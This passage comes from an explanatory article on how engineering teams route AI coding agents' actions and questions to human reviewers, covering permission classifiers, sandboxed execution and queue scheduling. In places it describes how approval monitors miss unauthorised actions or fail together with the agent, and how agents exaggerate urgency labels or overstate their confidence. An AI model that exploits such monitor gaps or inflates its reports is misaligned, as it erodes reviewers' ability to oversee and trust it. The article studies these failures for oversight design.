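The two tests do point to the same cause for the misses. In most of those Anthropic examined, the classifier had identified the danger but wrongly inferred that the user had consented. Ambiguous prompts make that mistake more likely. The classifier also missed 94.4% of unauthorised actions affecting a single object, compared with 77.6% of those with the widest reach, perhaps because a bulk deletion looks more alarming than deleting one wrong branch.

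Since April, Anthropic has switched the classifier's default model from Claude Sonnet 4.6 to Sonnet 5, added more rules, and enabled it to detect whether a command would discard unsaved changes to the code. After the safety company Apollo Research attacked the classifier with artificial cases, Anthropic's improvements cut its miss rate on them from 12% to 7%. But most edits to project files still skip the classifier, which is how 51 of the misses happened.

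A later test of the Sonnet 5 version also found gaps, though it didn't use the ambiguous prompts. In *Ajar*, Sharma, Lin and colleagues (2026) tested whether several permission systems would allow actions that a task didn't need, such as paying an unknown account. They gave more weight to actions that were irreversible or affected other people. Auto mode allowed 30% of the weighted total. It refused at most 2.5% of the legitimate actions, and every other system refused more of the same actions. Auto mode is meant to stop dangerous actions, not unnecessary ones, so it was bound to allow some of the latter.

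### Predicting the user's decision

Another kind of filter learns from a person's earlier decisions. For *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents*, Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025) asked 205 people to decide what an imaginary assistant could share, such as a passport number with a travel-booking service. Their predictor gives a language model the person's past answers and some background, along with confident predictions based on people who answered similarly.

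The predictor was right 85.1% of the time. Always predicting "share" would have been right 69% of the time, because people allowed most requests. Without any past answers, the predictor's accuracy was only 66.9%, but answers from one to four earlier tasks raised it to 77.7%.

Its mistakes included allowing 15.2% of the requests that people had refused. When it made only its most confident predictions, accuracy rose to 94.4%, but it covered just 25.9% of requests and left the rest to the person.

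Even these figures cover only the easier decisions. Participants could answer "always" or "never", or give a yes or no that applied only once. Wu and colleagues tested the predictor only on the "always" and "never" answers, which made up about 45% of the total. For the other requests, people wanted the assistant to ask again next time.

On the tasks that Sharma and colleagues used, the weighted share of unneeded actions that the same predictor allowed fell from 8.1% to 2.2% when it was given past decisions. But those decisions came from the test's own correct answers. A predictor that learns from a tired reviewer's approvals would learn to approve the same things the reviewer approved without reading.

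Other researchers are improving the method. *Structure-Aware Transformers for Hierarchical Authorization in Personal AI Agents* (Cui, Ding and Bi, 2026) describes a way to prevent contradictory predictions, such as refusing access to a calendar while allowing changes to an appointment in it. *Let the Agent Do It?* describes Hedwig, a system that uses developers' decisions and feedback to adjust when a coding agent asks for input.

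### Reviewing work later

Some cases need a person but not right away, so a system can hold them for a digest. If a reviewer reads a digest every four hours, cases wait an average of two hours before the reviewer starts reading it. That delay is usually acceptable for finished work, but not for an alert about exposed passwords.

Vorwerck describes an engineer at Nuro, a self-driving company, who left an agent running from 10 PM to 5 AM and found three finished code changes to review in the morning. The engineer had earlier built a filter that approved the routine 90% of actions and sent the rest to a person. Claude Code also lists recently blocked actions, and the user can approve one later while the agent works on something else.

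A digest doesn't make people read more carefully, so it suits cases where a mistake is easy to undo.

If an agent's action is reversible, the agent can go ahead without stopping for permission, and a person can review the result afterwards. *AgentTrust* (2026) uses a risk scale whose first test is whether an action can be undone without outside help such as backups. If it can't, the action counts as high risk.

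Software can make more actions reversible by trying them in a protected copy first. The command `make clean` normally deletes temporary build files, but in a badly written project it could delete the source code. An approver who sees only the command can't tell which will happen. *Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) presents Caper, a system that runs each command in an isolated environment and records what it changes. A language model then reads this record and either keeps the changes or restores the earlier state.

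The researchers tested Caper inside Claude Code as a replacement for auto mode's classifier, using the same models for both. With Caper, the share of tasks that ended in harm fell from 14.8% to 10.0% on one set, and from 62.7% to 6.9% on another where the danger was hidden inside a tool. Both versions used an OpenAI model to judge actions, so the figures for auto mode don't describe the version Anthropic ships.

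Seeing the effects also prevented false alarms. In Caper's own test environment, a model blocked 61.8% of harmless commands that looked identical to dangerous ones when it judged them without the record, and 1.0% when it had the record. This reduces the load on reviewers if blocked commands go to them.

Restoring files can't undo a password leak, so Caper disconnects the isolated environment from the network. This makes the environment harder to use for work that depends on outside services. Actions also become harder to undo once other agents have built on the results, so someone still has to review them reasonably soon.

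### Mistakes that never enter the queue

A team that adjusts its filter in response to complaints will tend to loosen it. People may complain when the filter wrongly blocks an action, because the agent's work suffers. An action it wrongly allows never reaches the reviewers, so the mistake may go unnoticed until the damage appears. Anthropic had 10,000 ordinary actions for measuring false blocks but only 52 real unwanted actions for measuring misses.

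A filter may also miss the same problems that the agents miss. In the Hong Kong and Zurich test, the agent and the classifier both ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6. *Correlated Failures of AI Approval Monitors* (2026) notes that language models give the same wrong answers far more often than they would if their errors were independent. *Self-Attribution Bias* (2026) finds that a model can judge the same action differently when it appears to be the model's own. Hiding the agent's explanations from the classifier may reduce this bias, but it can't supply knowledge that both the agent and the classifier lack.

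One remedy is to have people check a random sample of the actions the filter allowed, but this can take a lot of time. Suppose a filter allows 10,000 actions in a week, including ten that a person should have stopped, and each check takes three minutes. Checking 100 actions takes five hours and has only about a 10% chance of including any of the ten. A 95% chance requires about 2,600 checks, or 130 hours. Reviewers would probably also miss some of the mistakes they saw, because the mistakes are so rare.

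Reviewers can save time by checking riskier actions more often. If all ten mistakes were among 500 irreversible actions, checking about 130 of those would give the same 95% chance of finding at least one mistake, and would take six and a half hours. The team should still sample some of the other actions, in case it has misjudged which ones are risky.

A different model can check every action, so that a person sees only the ones on which the two models disagree. If the second model wrongly objected to 0.4% of the harmless actions, it would send reviewers about 40 extra cases a week, or two hours of work. If it caught 83% of dangerous actions and its errors were independent of the first model's, it would find about eight of the ten mistakes. The more the two models' errors overlap, the fewer it would find.

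Using a different model to check a decision may not be enough if both models rely on the same evidence. *Correlated Failures of AI Approval Monitors* gives the example of an agent that pays invoices. An attacker forges an email with a new bank account number, and three models that check the payment against that email all approve it. A single model could detect the fraud by comparing the account with the one used for earlier payments to the supplier.

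## Which waiting case a reviewer should take first

Merging and filtering leave fewer cases for people, but someone still has to decide which to take first. The simplest policy is to take cases in order of arrival, which also prevents anyone from jumping the queue by making a question sound urgent. But a report of exposed passwords then waits behind every earlier question about code style.

Suppose again that a reviewer can handle 20 cases an hour and receives 18, of which two are urgent and 16 routine. In the second policy below, the reviewer finishes the case in hand and then takes any urgent case before the routine ones. The table gives the average minutes before a review starts:

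| | Urgent cases | Routine cases | All cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Order of arrival | 27 | 27 | 27 |
| Urgent first | 3 | 30 | 27 |

Putting urgent cases first leaves the overall average wait at 27 minutes, because the reviewer has the same amount of work in either order. For each urgent case that waits 24 minutes less, eight routine cases each wait three minutes longer. If a minute's delay does ten times as much harm to an urgent case as to a routine one, putting urgent cases first cuts the total harm by 44%.

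The benefit depends on urgent cases being rare. If ten of the 18 cases were urgent, those ten would wait 5.4 minutes and the routine ones would wait 54. Agents that label too many cases urgent can therefore spoil the policy for everyone.

Reordering can also lower the average wait across all cases if some are quicker to review than others. *Evaluation of wait time saving effectiveness of triage algorithms* (2023) points out that an algorithm could identify the short jobs and move them up. Suppose half of the 18 cases take one minute each and the other half take five. The average wait is 19.5 minutes in order of arrival and 12.6 if the reviewer takes short cases first. The long cases wait only about three and a half minutes more than they would in order of arrival.

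### Delay cost per minute of reviewer time

An urgent case may also be a long one, so a reviewer needs a way to weigh urgency against length. The standard rule is to take the case with the highest value of:

cost of one more minute's delay ÷ minutes of reviewer time needed

Smith's rule is to take the case with the highest ratio of delay cost to expected review time first, and it applies to a fixed batch of cases. For a continuing stream, the same ordering is called the c-mu rule, where c is the delay cost and mu (μ) is the rate at which a reviewer handles cases of that type.

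Suppose a security report takes 20 minutes to review and each minute of delay does 5 units of harm, while a clarifying question takes two minutes and each minute of delay does 1 unit. If the reviewer takes the report first, the question waits 20 minutes, which does 20 units of harm. If the reviewer takes the question first, the report waits two minutes, which does 10. The question should go first, although the report is five times as urgent. The rule gives the same answer, because the question scores 0.5 (1 ÷ 2) and the report scores 0.25 (5 ÷ 20).

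Swapping two neighbouring cases doesn't change the wait for any other case in the batch, since the pair takes 22 minutes either way. Whenever a lower-scoring case is directly ahead of a higher-scoring one, swapping them reduces the total loss from waiting. Once the cases are ordered from highest score to lowest, no swap can improve the result.

The rule is also optimal when new cases keep arriving, as long as one reviewer handles them all, each case's delay cost per minute stays constant, and the order of review doesn't affect which cases arrive. A team can estimate review times from past cases of the same type. The delay cost is harder to estimate, and the waiting agent may have to supply it.

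### Where the rule fails

When a case has a deadline, the harm from waiting doesn't grow steadily with each minute. If an agent needs approval before a release window closes in ten minutes, a nine-minute wait may do no harm, while an eleven-minute wait may set the agent back a whole day. A reviewer who has time to meet every deadline can take the case with the earliest deadline first. When there isn't enough time, that order can waste effort on cases that will be late anyway. Meeting deadlines may also be the wrong goal. Yao and Zhang, engineers at Georgia Tech who study how one person can help several robots, note that rules for meeting as many deadlines as possible aren't designed to make the robots perform well.

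The harm from delay can also grow over time. A finished code change may be safe to leave for a day, but after three days it may conflict with what other agents have written since. Updating a case's score as it waits accounts for gradual increases in harm, but not for a sudden increase that is about to happen. If a case blocks other agents, its score should include their delays as well as its own.

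Some waiting cases resolve without a reviewer. A reviewer who answers a question that the agent was about to answer by searching uses time that another agent needed. Wang and colleagues rely on this possibility to prove that scoring each task separately can put the wrong one first.

The rule can also leave reviewers idle if they have different skills. Suppose a generalist can review only code and a specialist can review both code and security. Two code cases and two security cases are waiting, and each takes ten minutes to review. Each minute of waiting adds a penalty of 3 for a code case and 2 for a security case. Under the rule, both reviewers start with code, and then the generalist sits idle while the specialist reviews the security cases. The total penalty is 60. If the generalist instead takes both code cases and the specialist takes both security cases, the last review ends ten minutes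 earlier and the total penalty is 50.

### Routine cases that wait too long

If urgent cases always go first, a routine one may wait indefinitely, a problem called *starvation*. If routine cases rise from 16 to 19 an hour, the routine backlog starts growing by about one case an hour. Urgent cases still wait only a little over three minutes, so a team that watches only those won't notice the backlog.

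One remedy is to raise a case's priority as it waits. Suppose every case gains points as it waits, and urgent cases gain them five times as fast. An urgent case then can't overtake a routine one that has waited more than five times as long. In the example at 18 cases an hour, urgent cases would wait 8.2 minutes on average and routine ones 29.3. Compared with always taking urgent cases first, this adds about five minutes to the average urgent wait and cuts about 40 seconds from the average routine wait, so it is worth doing only if very long routine waits are particularly harmful.

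A team can also reserve every fifth review for the oldest routine case. A busy reviewer then completes at least four routine cases an hour, and an urgent case seldom waits more than one extra review. Neither remedy adds capacity, so a team that receives more cases than it can handle still has to filter more of them or find more reviewers.

A third option is a limit on waiting time, after which any case moves to the front. Baltruschat, Steinmeister and colleagues (2020), in *Smart chest X-ray worklist prioritization using artificial intelligence*, tested one in a simulation of a hospital in Hamburg. They based the workload on records of 1,408 chest X-rays and simulated about a million. An AI model looked for eight kinds of finding in each X-ray and moved the most urgent, such as a collapsed lung, up the list. The table gives minutes until the radiologist's report:

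| | Collapsed lung: average | Collapsed lung: longest | Normal X-ray: average | Normal X-ray: longest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Order of arrival | 80 | 890 | 80 | 940 |
| AI order | 36 | 1,178 | 114 | 2,093 |
| AI order with a waiting limit | 39 | 979 | 114 | 1,412 |

The AI order more than halved the average wait for collapsed lungs but lengthened the longest wait, because the model missed 18% of them and those X-rays could fall to the end of the list. The waiting limit removed about two-thirds of that increase and added only three minutes to the average wait. Making the model more sensitive, so that it missed only 5%, raised so many false alarms that the longest wait for a collapsed lung grew to 1,293 minutes.

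### The cost of switching

These calculations assume that a review takes the same time whatever the reviewer was doing before. But an engineer who turns from a payment system to a phone app needs time to recall how the app works. Suppose this takes one of the three minutes per case. If grouping cases by project avoids half of the switches, the average review takes 2.5 minutes and capacity rises from 20 cases an hour to 24. At 18 cases an hour, the average wait before a review starts falls from 27 minutes to 7.5. Putting urgent cases first can't reduce the average wait, because it only moves delay from some cases to others.

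Interruptions also add switching time, which delays routine cases. If the reviewer dropped routine work as soon as an urgent case arrived, urgent cases would wait about 20 seconds instead of three minutes. But with two urgent cases an hour, this would interrupt a routine review about 1.6 times an hour. If the reviewer needed an extra minute to resume the review each time, the average routine case would take over ten minutes longer to finish, because the reviewer has so little spare time. Interrupting may still be right for exposed passwords, but not for everything that an agent marks as urgent.

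### One operator, several robots

Experiments with robots have tested letting software choose the order in which a person handles waiting cases. In *Task Switching and Single vs. Multiple Alarms for Supervisory Control*, by Lewis, Chien and colleagues, volunteers supervised simulated robots that searched an office building for disaster victims. Their main job was to mark victims on a map, but they also had to steer robots out of trouble.

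In the first experiment, 30 people each supervised six robots in three 15-minute sessions. One session had no alarms, another listed every robot in trouble, and a third showed one alarm at a time in order of arrival. Operators turned to a robot with a victim in view sooner when they saw the full list, even though all the faults were equally hard to fix and the order should not have mattered. The delays before they turned to these robots totalled 1,303 seconds with the full list, 1,548 with one alarm at a time and 1,559 without alarms. The number of victims found did not differ significantly.

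The second experiment, with another 30 people and eight robots, included faults that took different lengths of time to fix. It compared the full list with two versions that showed one alarm at a time, either the quickest repair first or the oldest alarm first. These were the averages per session:

| | Full list | Quickest repair first | Order of arrival |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faults repaired | 17.8 | 17.0 | 15.7 |
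| Victims seen by a robot but not marked | 15 | 13 | 11 |
| False or duplicate marks | 1.1 | 1.2 | 2.0 |

Taking the quickest repair first maximises the number of jobs completed if the order doesn't affect how well the operator works. Here it led to about 8% more repairs than order of arrival, a difference of borderline statistical significance. It led to no more repairs than letting operators choose for themselves. Simulations without people can show a much larger benefit. In *Scheduling for Humans and Team Size Issues in Multirobot Supervisory Control*, robots surveyed an area much faster when the scheduling rule favoured short jobs than when it followed order of arrival.

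Chien, Lewis and colleagues (2012) first reported the second experiment in *Scheduling Operator Attention for Multi-Robot Control* and concluded that software can schedule an operator's attention effectively. Lewis and colleagues later concluded from both experiments that directing people to a particular robot made them less efficient. The results partly support both conclusions. With the full list, operators made the most repairs but also missed the most victims and felt the most frustration, perhaps because they spent more of their attention on the alarms.

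Lewis, Chien and colleagues, in *Task Switching and Cognitively Compatible guidance for Control of Multiple Robots*, tested whether a fixed order has drawbacks because it sends people to robots farther from the last one, where they have to get their bearings again. The distance between successive robots did not differ significantly between the full list and a fixed order in either experiment, so the researchers left the cause open. The fixed orders also hid all the other alarms, so the experiments can't separate the effect of losing the choice from that of losing the overview. For agents, a sensible compromise might be to recommend the next case but leave the rest of the list visible.

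Unlike either kind of queue, the scoring method of Dahiya and colleagues can send an operator to a robot that hasn't yet failed. It can rank a robot approaching a difficult stretch above one that is already stuck. In small simulated cases, with up to four robots and two operators, its results were within 13% of the optimum. In larger ones, with up to 25 robots, it did better than the simpler rules, the worst of which was helping stuck robots at random.

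This suggests that a reviewer might sometimes do more good by checking a risky plan than by answering the next question. But the model includes no penalty for moving an operator from one robot to another, although the experiments with people suggest there is one.

### Emergency scans on a shared list

Radiologists already work from lists that AI reorders. The software checks each scan for signs of an emergency and moves suspected cases up the list. By late 2025, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had cleared more than 87 such tools.

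*Impact of AI-Triage on Radiologist Report Turnaround Time* (Thompson, Fergus and colleagues, 2025), a study by researchers from the FDA and the University of Chicago, covers 11,252 chest scans that one hospital took before and after introducing a tool that detects blood clots in the lungs. During working hours, the average time to report a scan with a clot fell from 69 minutes to 47. On nights and weekends, it fell from 45 minutes to 42, which could easily be chance.

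A queueing model predicted savings of 30 minutes in working hours and two minutes at other times. In the model, three radiologists would be busy about 95% of the time in working hours and 64% otherwise, so outside working hours there was rarely much of a queue to reorder. The model's agreement with the measured savings is weaker evidence than it seems, because the prediction assumes three radiologists and the department usually had three or four. With four, the model predicts almost no saving even in working hours. The researchers also excluded nearly a third of the scans because of faulty timestamps.

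Faster review may not speed up what happens afterwards. Woznitza, Smith and colleagues (2026), in *AI-based chest X-ray prioritization in the lung cancer diagnostic pathway*, ran a randomised trial with 93,326 chest X-rays at five English hospital trusts. On randomly chosen days, AI software moved suspicious X-rays up for immediate reporting. Radiologists could see its findings on all days, so the trial tested only the effect of changing the order. The median time to a report fell from 47 hours to 34. But the median time to a follow-up CT scan was 53 days in both groups, and the time to a lung cancer diagnosis was 44 days with the reordering and 46 without, a difference well within what chance could produce.

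The researchers think the hospitals lacked the capacity to act on the faster reports. In an earlier study, some of them found that reporting X-rays immediately and sending patients for a CT scan the same day cut the median time to diagnosis from 63 days to 32. Similarly, approving an agent's code an hour sooner doesn't help if the code then waits for a weekly release.

A much larger improvement in Singapore came mostly from faster reporting. In *Impact of AI-Triaged Worklists and AI-Assisted Report Generation on Radiology Turnaround Times* (Sridharan, Png and colleagues, 2026), eight radiologists reported 1,054 chest X-rays in order of arrival and later reported the same ones with AI that sorted the list and drafted the reports. The average time from the start of a session to a finished report fell by 91%. It fell by 89% even for normal X-rays, which the AI put last, so reordering alone could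 not have caused the improvement. Radiologists spent a median of 12 seconds on each normal X-ray, down from two minutes. The study measured speed but not accuracy, so we can't tell from it whether they still read carefully.

### Urgent cases that no tool detects

When a tool moves some scans up the queue, all the others wait longer, including emergencies it wasn't built to detect. Mastrianni, Deshpande and colleagues (2025), in *A Quantitative Framework to Predict Wait-Time Impacts Due to AI-Triage Devices*, modelled this for one radiologist reading brain scans. In their example, one tool detects blocked arteries and another detects subdural bleeding, which occurs between the brain and its outer covering. No tool detects subarachnoid bleeding, which occurs closer to the brain and which they assumed is more urgent than subdural bleeding.

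Suppose the radiologist is busy 80% of the time, finishes each scan before starting another, and takes all flagged scans first, in order of arrival. The paper's formulas and inputs then give these average waits in minutes:

| Condition | Has a tool | Without AI | With both tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blocked artery | Yes | 120 | 38 |
| Subdural bleeding | Yes | 120 | 37 |
| Subarachnoid bleeding | No | 120 | 140 |

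Patients with subarachnoid bleeding wait almost four times as long as those with the less urgent subdural kind, only because nobody installed a tool to flag their condition. Ranking blocked arteries above subdural bleeding shortens the wait for patients with blocked arteries by another four minutes and lengthens it for those with subdural bleeding by about one, but does almost nothing for patients whose condition has no tool. A few of them do benefit, because the subdural tool wrongly flags their scans.

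These results come from a model, and Mastrianni and colleagues had no hospital data on several tools sharing a list. The same thing could happen in a fleet. If a security scanner and a spending monitor each move their own alerts to the front, a privacy problem that neither can detect will wait longer than it would without them. Mastrianni and colleagues warn that an evaluation covering only the conditions a tool targets would miss this delay, so a team should also track how long unflagged cases wait and how many turn out to be urgent.

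## How agents signal urgency and why the labels lose meaning

In the study by Wilmers and colleagues, an Anthropic engineer complained that agents are like children who ask for help with a juice box and a cut finger "with the same level of concern". Hochstein connects this with a long-standing idea in automation research, that a machine working alongside people needs some model of what they are doing and intend to do. The agents have no such model of the engineer, so they can't judge when an interruption is worthwhile.

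A reviewer who handles urgent cases first has to know which ones are urgent, and often only the waiting agent can supply that information. An *urgency label* is an agent's own statement of how soon or how badly its case needs a person.

### What a useful label contains

If the label is only a word such as "critical", the reviewer has to open the case to find out what is wrong, which uses up the attention that the label should save. Six facts are usually enough to place a case in the queue. The table fills them in for two of the requests that reached the engineer with five coding agents:

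| | Exposed passwords | Choice of database design |
|---|---|---|
| Stakes | Customers' accounts | Two days of rework |
| Deadline | Already urgent, and worse every minute | Tomorrow, when other agents start building on it |
| Reversibility | New passwords help, but nobody can recall stolen data | Easy to change today, hard after launch |
| Confidence | Sure that the passwords are visible, unsure whether they still work | 70% in favour of the first design |
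| Already tried | Closing the server, but the agent lacks permission | Searching old project discussions |
| If nobody answers | The server stays open | The agent starts on the first design |

The last row may be the most useful. The database agent has a reasonable default, so its question can wait until tomorrow, and the engineer may not need to answer it at all.

A single confidence figure can hide what an agent is unsure about. An agent buying a shirt may hesitate because many shirts look alike or because the user never gave a size, and only the second problem needs a person. In *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents*, Matsnev (2026) had agents state their confidence in the next action separately from their doubt about whether the request was complete. Matsnev tested this with five language models on tasks, half of which lacked necessary details. On a set of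 simulated household tasks, the average F1 score was 73% higher than with a single confidence figure. The F1 score combines the share of the agents' questions that were needed with the share of needed questions they asked.

### What inflated labels cost

In the earlier example, a reviewer who can handle 20 cases an hour receives two urgent and 16 routine ones, and takes urgent cases first. The table shows the average minutes before a review starts as agents mark more of the routine cases urgent:

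| Routine cases marked urgent | Wait for cases marked urgent | Wait for cases marked routine | Share of urgent labels that are true |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3 | 30 | 100% |
| 8 of 16 | 5.4 | 54 | 20% |
| 12 of 16 | 9 | 90 | 14% |
| 15 of 16 | 18 | 180 | 12% |
| All 16 | 27 | – | 11% |

When every case carries the urgent label, true emergencies wait nine times as long as they do with honest labels. The average wait over all cases is 27 minutes in every row, so a team that tracks only the average won't notice the longer wait for emergencies.

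Agents also gain more from exaggerating as more of them do it. When the reviewer is busy 90% of the time, a case marked routine waits ten times as long as one marked urgent, however many agents exaggerate. Labeling a routine case honestly therefore makes it wait 27 minutes longer than labeling it urgent when nobody exaggerates, and 162 minutes longer when almost everybody does. An agent that cares only about its own wait has no reason to be the first to stop.

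Delay does the most harm to an emergency labeled routine, which waits 30 minutes if the other labels are accurate and 54 minutes if half of the routine cases are marked urgent.

### Cheap talk

Economists call a message *cheap talk* if the sender gives up nothing by sending it and the receiver can't verify it. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) shows that when the two want somewhat different things, the sender of such a message reveals only a range in which the truth lies.

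Suppose a case's urgency is equally likely to be any number from 0 to 100. The reviewer wants to treat each case according to its true urgency, but each agent wants its case treated as 12 points more urgent than it is. If the reviewer takes exact numbers at face value, agents add 12. If the reviewer learns to subtract 12, agents add 24. This cycle continues, so exact numbers can't remain reliable.

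Two broad labels can keep their meaning. Suppose that, on a scale from 0 to 100, "low" means below 26 and "high" means above it. The reviewer then treats a low case as 13 and a high one as 63, the midpoints of the two ranges. An agent whose case is at exactly 26 would like it treated as 38, which is 25 points from either midpoint. If the case is less urgent, 13 is closer than 63 to what the agent wants, so it does best to choose "low" honestly.

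The more an agent's wishes differ from the reviewer's, the fewer labels can be informative. Under the formulas in *Truthful AI Advisors* (Hasani Balyani, Mousavi Davoudi and colleagues, 2026), two labels can be informative only if the difference is below 25 points, three only if it is below about 8, and five only if it is below 2.5. A five-level priority scale can therefore work only if agents want almost exactly what the reviewer wants. Wolitzky (2024) points out in the lecture notes *Cheap Talk* that messages convey nothing if the sender always wants the same response. An agent rewarded only for finishing its own task comes close to this, because it wants to go first whatever its case is about.

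Language models don't seem to play this game the way the theory predicts. Hasani Balyani and colleagues told eight models the true value, the size of their bias and how the payoffs worked, and collected nearly 40,000 messages. The models mostly reported the true value plus their bias. With a bias of one point on the 100-point scale, 99.5% of the reports were within 0.2 points of that sum. Telling the models to maximise their own payoff made almost no difference compared with telling them to be honest. On a measure where 1 means that the message reveals everything, the average at a bias of 12 points was 0.82, although the theory predicts at most 0.18. (The averages leave out one model that often broke the required format.)

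A reviewer who knows how much a model exaggerates could therefore subtract that amount from its score, but only if the score is below the top of the scale. On a scale ending at 100, an agent that adds 12 points reports 100 whether it started from 90 or 95, so the reviewer can't recover the original score. Subtraction is also impossible when the agent reports only a word such as "urgent".

The experiment's design also favored honesty. The receiver was a program that had learned each model's bias from past messages, so a vague answer would have hurt the model more than an exaggeration the receiver could correct for. Hasani Balyani and colleagues acknowledge that their results don't show what models would do where vagueness helps them. The models also hadn't been trained in the game. An agent trained on thousands of tasks in which "urgent" brought a quicker answer might learn to use the word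 whenever it was stuck.

### Penalties for silence

Agents can also report too much even when they don't want attention. Takáts (2006), in *A Theory of “Crying Wolf”*, models banks that have to report suspicious transactions to the government. Reporting costs a bank money and brings it no direct benefit, but the government fines the bank if it fails to report a transaction that prosecutors later prove was money laundering. Nobody fines it for reporting an innocent customer. If the fine is high enough, an uncertain bank reports every transaction, and the government learns as little as if the bank had reported none.

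The same arithmetic applies to agents. Suppose an agent judges correctly 90% of the time whether its case is urgent. Of the 18 cases an hour, 3.4 will look urgent, and 1.8 of those will be. The other 14.6 will look routine, but one in 73 of those will be an emergency. If missing an emergency is more than 73 times as bad for the agent as raising a flag, it will therefore flag every case.

If agents flag only the cases that look urgent, they fail to flag about one emergency every five hours, but emergencies wait about six minutes on average, including the unflagged ones. If agents flag everything, they catch those emergencies too, but all emergencies then wait 27 minutes.

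Takáts recommends lower fines and a fee for each report. He also finds that fines should fall as money laundering becomes more harmful, because the government would then investigate more and a bank that stayed silent would be more likely to be fined. A team that starts auditing more unflagged cases could likewise reduce the penalty for each missed emergency it finds.

The evidence from banking is mixed. Takáts notes that American fines and reports had both risen while prosecutions for money laundering fell, although estimates of the amount laundered were stable. *The impact of anti money laundering oversight on banks' suspicious transaction reporting* (Gara, Manaresi and colleagues, 2019) found that inspections led Italian banks to file more reports, and not only low-quality ones. But *The Global Anti-Financial Crime System is Broken*, from the British security think tank RUSI, cites a study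 of Italian reports from 2009 to 2021 in which only one in 16 contributed relevant information to an ongoing criminal case. Accuracy appeared to fall as the number of reports rose. Both findings could be true if inspections lead careless banks to file useful reports while the total still grows faster than the number of useful ones.

Developers can put agents under pressure similar to the threat of a fine. After one agent fails to mention a security problem, they may instruct all agents to flag anything that could involve security, or penalise only missed emergencies in training.

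Takáts's model assumes that a report is too short to convey what the bank knows and that nobody can reconstruct that knowledge later. These assumptions fit agents less well, because an agent can attach a log to its report, and its transcript usually records what it had seen when it raised the alarm. A team can therefore penalise baseless alarms as well as missed emergencies.

### Honest errors

Even an agent with no reason to exaggerate can mislabel its case, because urgency depends on what else is waiting. A failed test may be the most serious problem one agent has handled all day, but that agent can't tell that another has just found exposed passwords.

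Agents also misjudge how likely they are to be wrong, and a case's need for review depends on that likelihood as well as on the stakes. They are usually overconfident, which makes risky cases look safe. A reviewer who discounts every label to correct for exaggeration would be even more likely to overlook these cases.

Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, measured the problem on 100 programming tasks. After an agent had finished each task, a second agent running on the same model estimated the chance that the work was correct. In the last column, 50% would be no better than tossing a coin:

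| Model | Actual success | Average estimate | Chance that a success gets a higher estimate than a failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 35% | 73% | 58% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 22% | 77% | 51% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 27% | 61% | 55% |

Estimates made before the work began separated successes from failures slightly better for all three models, although the differences could be due to chance. Kaddour and colleagues suggest that a plausible-looking solution reassures the agent that reviews it.

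Asking Claude during a task how likely it was to succeed revealed little about whether it would. Its average estimate fell from 58% a quarter of the way through to 17% at three quarters, and it fell slightly more on tasks that succeeded. An agent that escalated whenever its confidence dropped would therefore escalate on nearly every task.

Those models are about a year old, but overconfidence persists in newer ones. In *Blind Spots*, Suvarna, Desai and Elgohary (2026) asked three models to predict their success on command-line tasks before starting. On the easier of two task sets, the average prediction was too high by 13 percentage points for GLM-5.2, a large model, and by 22 and 38 points for two small ones, Tmax-9B and Qwen3.5-9B. On the harder set, the gaps were 15, 24 and 41 points, respectively.

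### When a bias changes the order

If every agent is overconfident by the same amount, a reviewer can still take the least confident first. Cases with true success chances of 40%, 55% and 70% would be reported as 60%, 75% and 90%, in the same order. In a fleet of identical agents, much of the bias may be uniform like this and leave the ranking intact. It would still defeat a fixed cut-off. If agents escalated only when their confidence was below 60%, none of the three cases would reach a person, although the first two should.

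Even a bias that all agents share can change the order of cases once the reviewer takes stakes into account. Suppose one case has a 20% chance of error and a loss of 100, and another has a 40% chance and a loss of 40. The expected losses are 20 and 16, so the reviewer should take the first case before the second. If both agents understate their chance of error by 15 points, the expected losses appear to be 5 and 10, and the reviewer takes the second case first.

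Biases that differ between models can change the order in which a reviewer checks their work, even when the stakes are equal. On one task that Suvarna and colleagues used, GLM-5.2 and Qwen3.5-9B both predicted an 88% chance of success, but GLM-5.2 succeeded in 26 of 32 attempts and Qwen3.5-9B in none. A reviewer who relied on the predictions would have no reason to check Qwen3.5-9B's work first.

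Subtracting each model's average error on that set of tasks gives 73% for GLM-5.2 and 47% for Qwen3.5-9B. This puts the two models in the right order, although 47% is still far too high for a model that never succeeded. A mixed fleet therefore needs a separate correction for each model, including each replacement.

Kaddour and colleagues found that a simple statistical adjustment removed almost all of the average error in GPT-5.2-Codex's estimates, but the adjustment can't make the estimates better at separating successes from failures. Writing "35%" on every task would also have corrected the average, and the reviewer would have had no way to rank the tasks.

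### Checking labels against outcomes

A team can estimate such corrections by recording what happened in earlier cases. If 30 of one model's last 40 urgent labels were justified and only four of another model's last 40 were, the first model's next alarm should usually go ahead of the second's. This also gives agents a reason to label honestly, provided that a bad record has consequences for them. But one in ten of the second model's alarms is real, and those emergencies wait longer because of its false alarms.

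Each agent's record builds up slowly. If 30 agents raise two true emergencies an hour between them, each agent raises one every 15 hours on average, so a team will usually have to pool the records of all agents that run on the same model and do similar work. The team also has to check some of the cases that agents marked routine, or it will learn about false alarms but not about missed emergencies.

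A quick response can make it hard to tell whether an urgent label was justified. If an engineer closes off a server before anyone steals the passwords on it, a careless reviewer would count the alarm as false because no harm followed. Reviewers could instead record whether an hour's delay would have mattered.

When agents state urgency as a probability, a scoring rule can give them the best expected score for reporting the probability they believe. The Brier score is the squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't, so a lower score is better. If a case has a 30% chance of being an emergency, an agent that states 30% has an expected score of 0.21, while one that states 90% has an expected score of 0.57. Understating the chance also makes the expected score worse.

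*Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (Hathidara, 2026) used this score to train a small language model on simulated household tasks. At each step, the model output its confidence that the whole task would succeed. The average gap between this confidence and the model's success rate fell from 0.42 to below 0.12. The model mainly learned to predict which tasks it would fail, and it remained much worse at telling failing attempts from successful ones at the same task. Its confidence estimates should therefore help a reviewer choose between tasks more than they help an agent detect that its current attempt is failing.

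In that training, the stated confidence didn't affect how soon the model got help. If a label also moves a case up the queue, the agent gains from exaggerating, and the penalty for a bad score has to outweigh that gain.

### Comparing cases side by side

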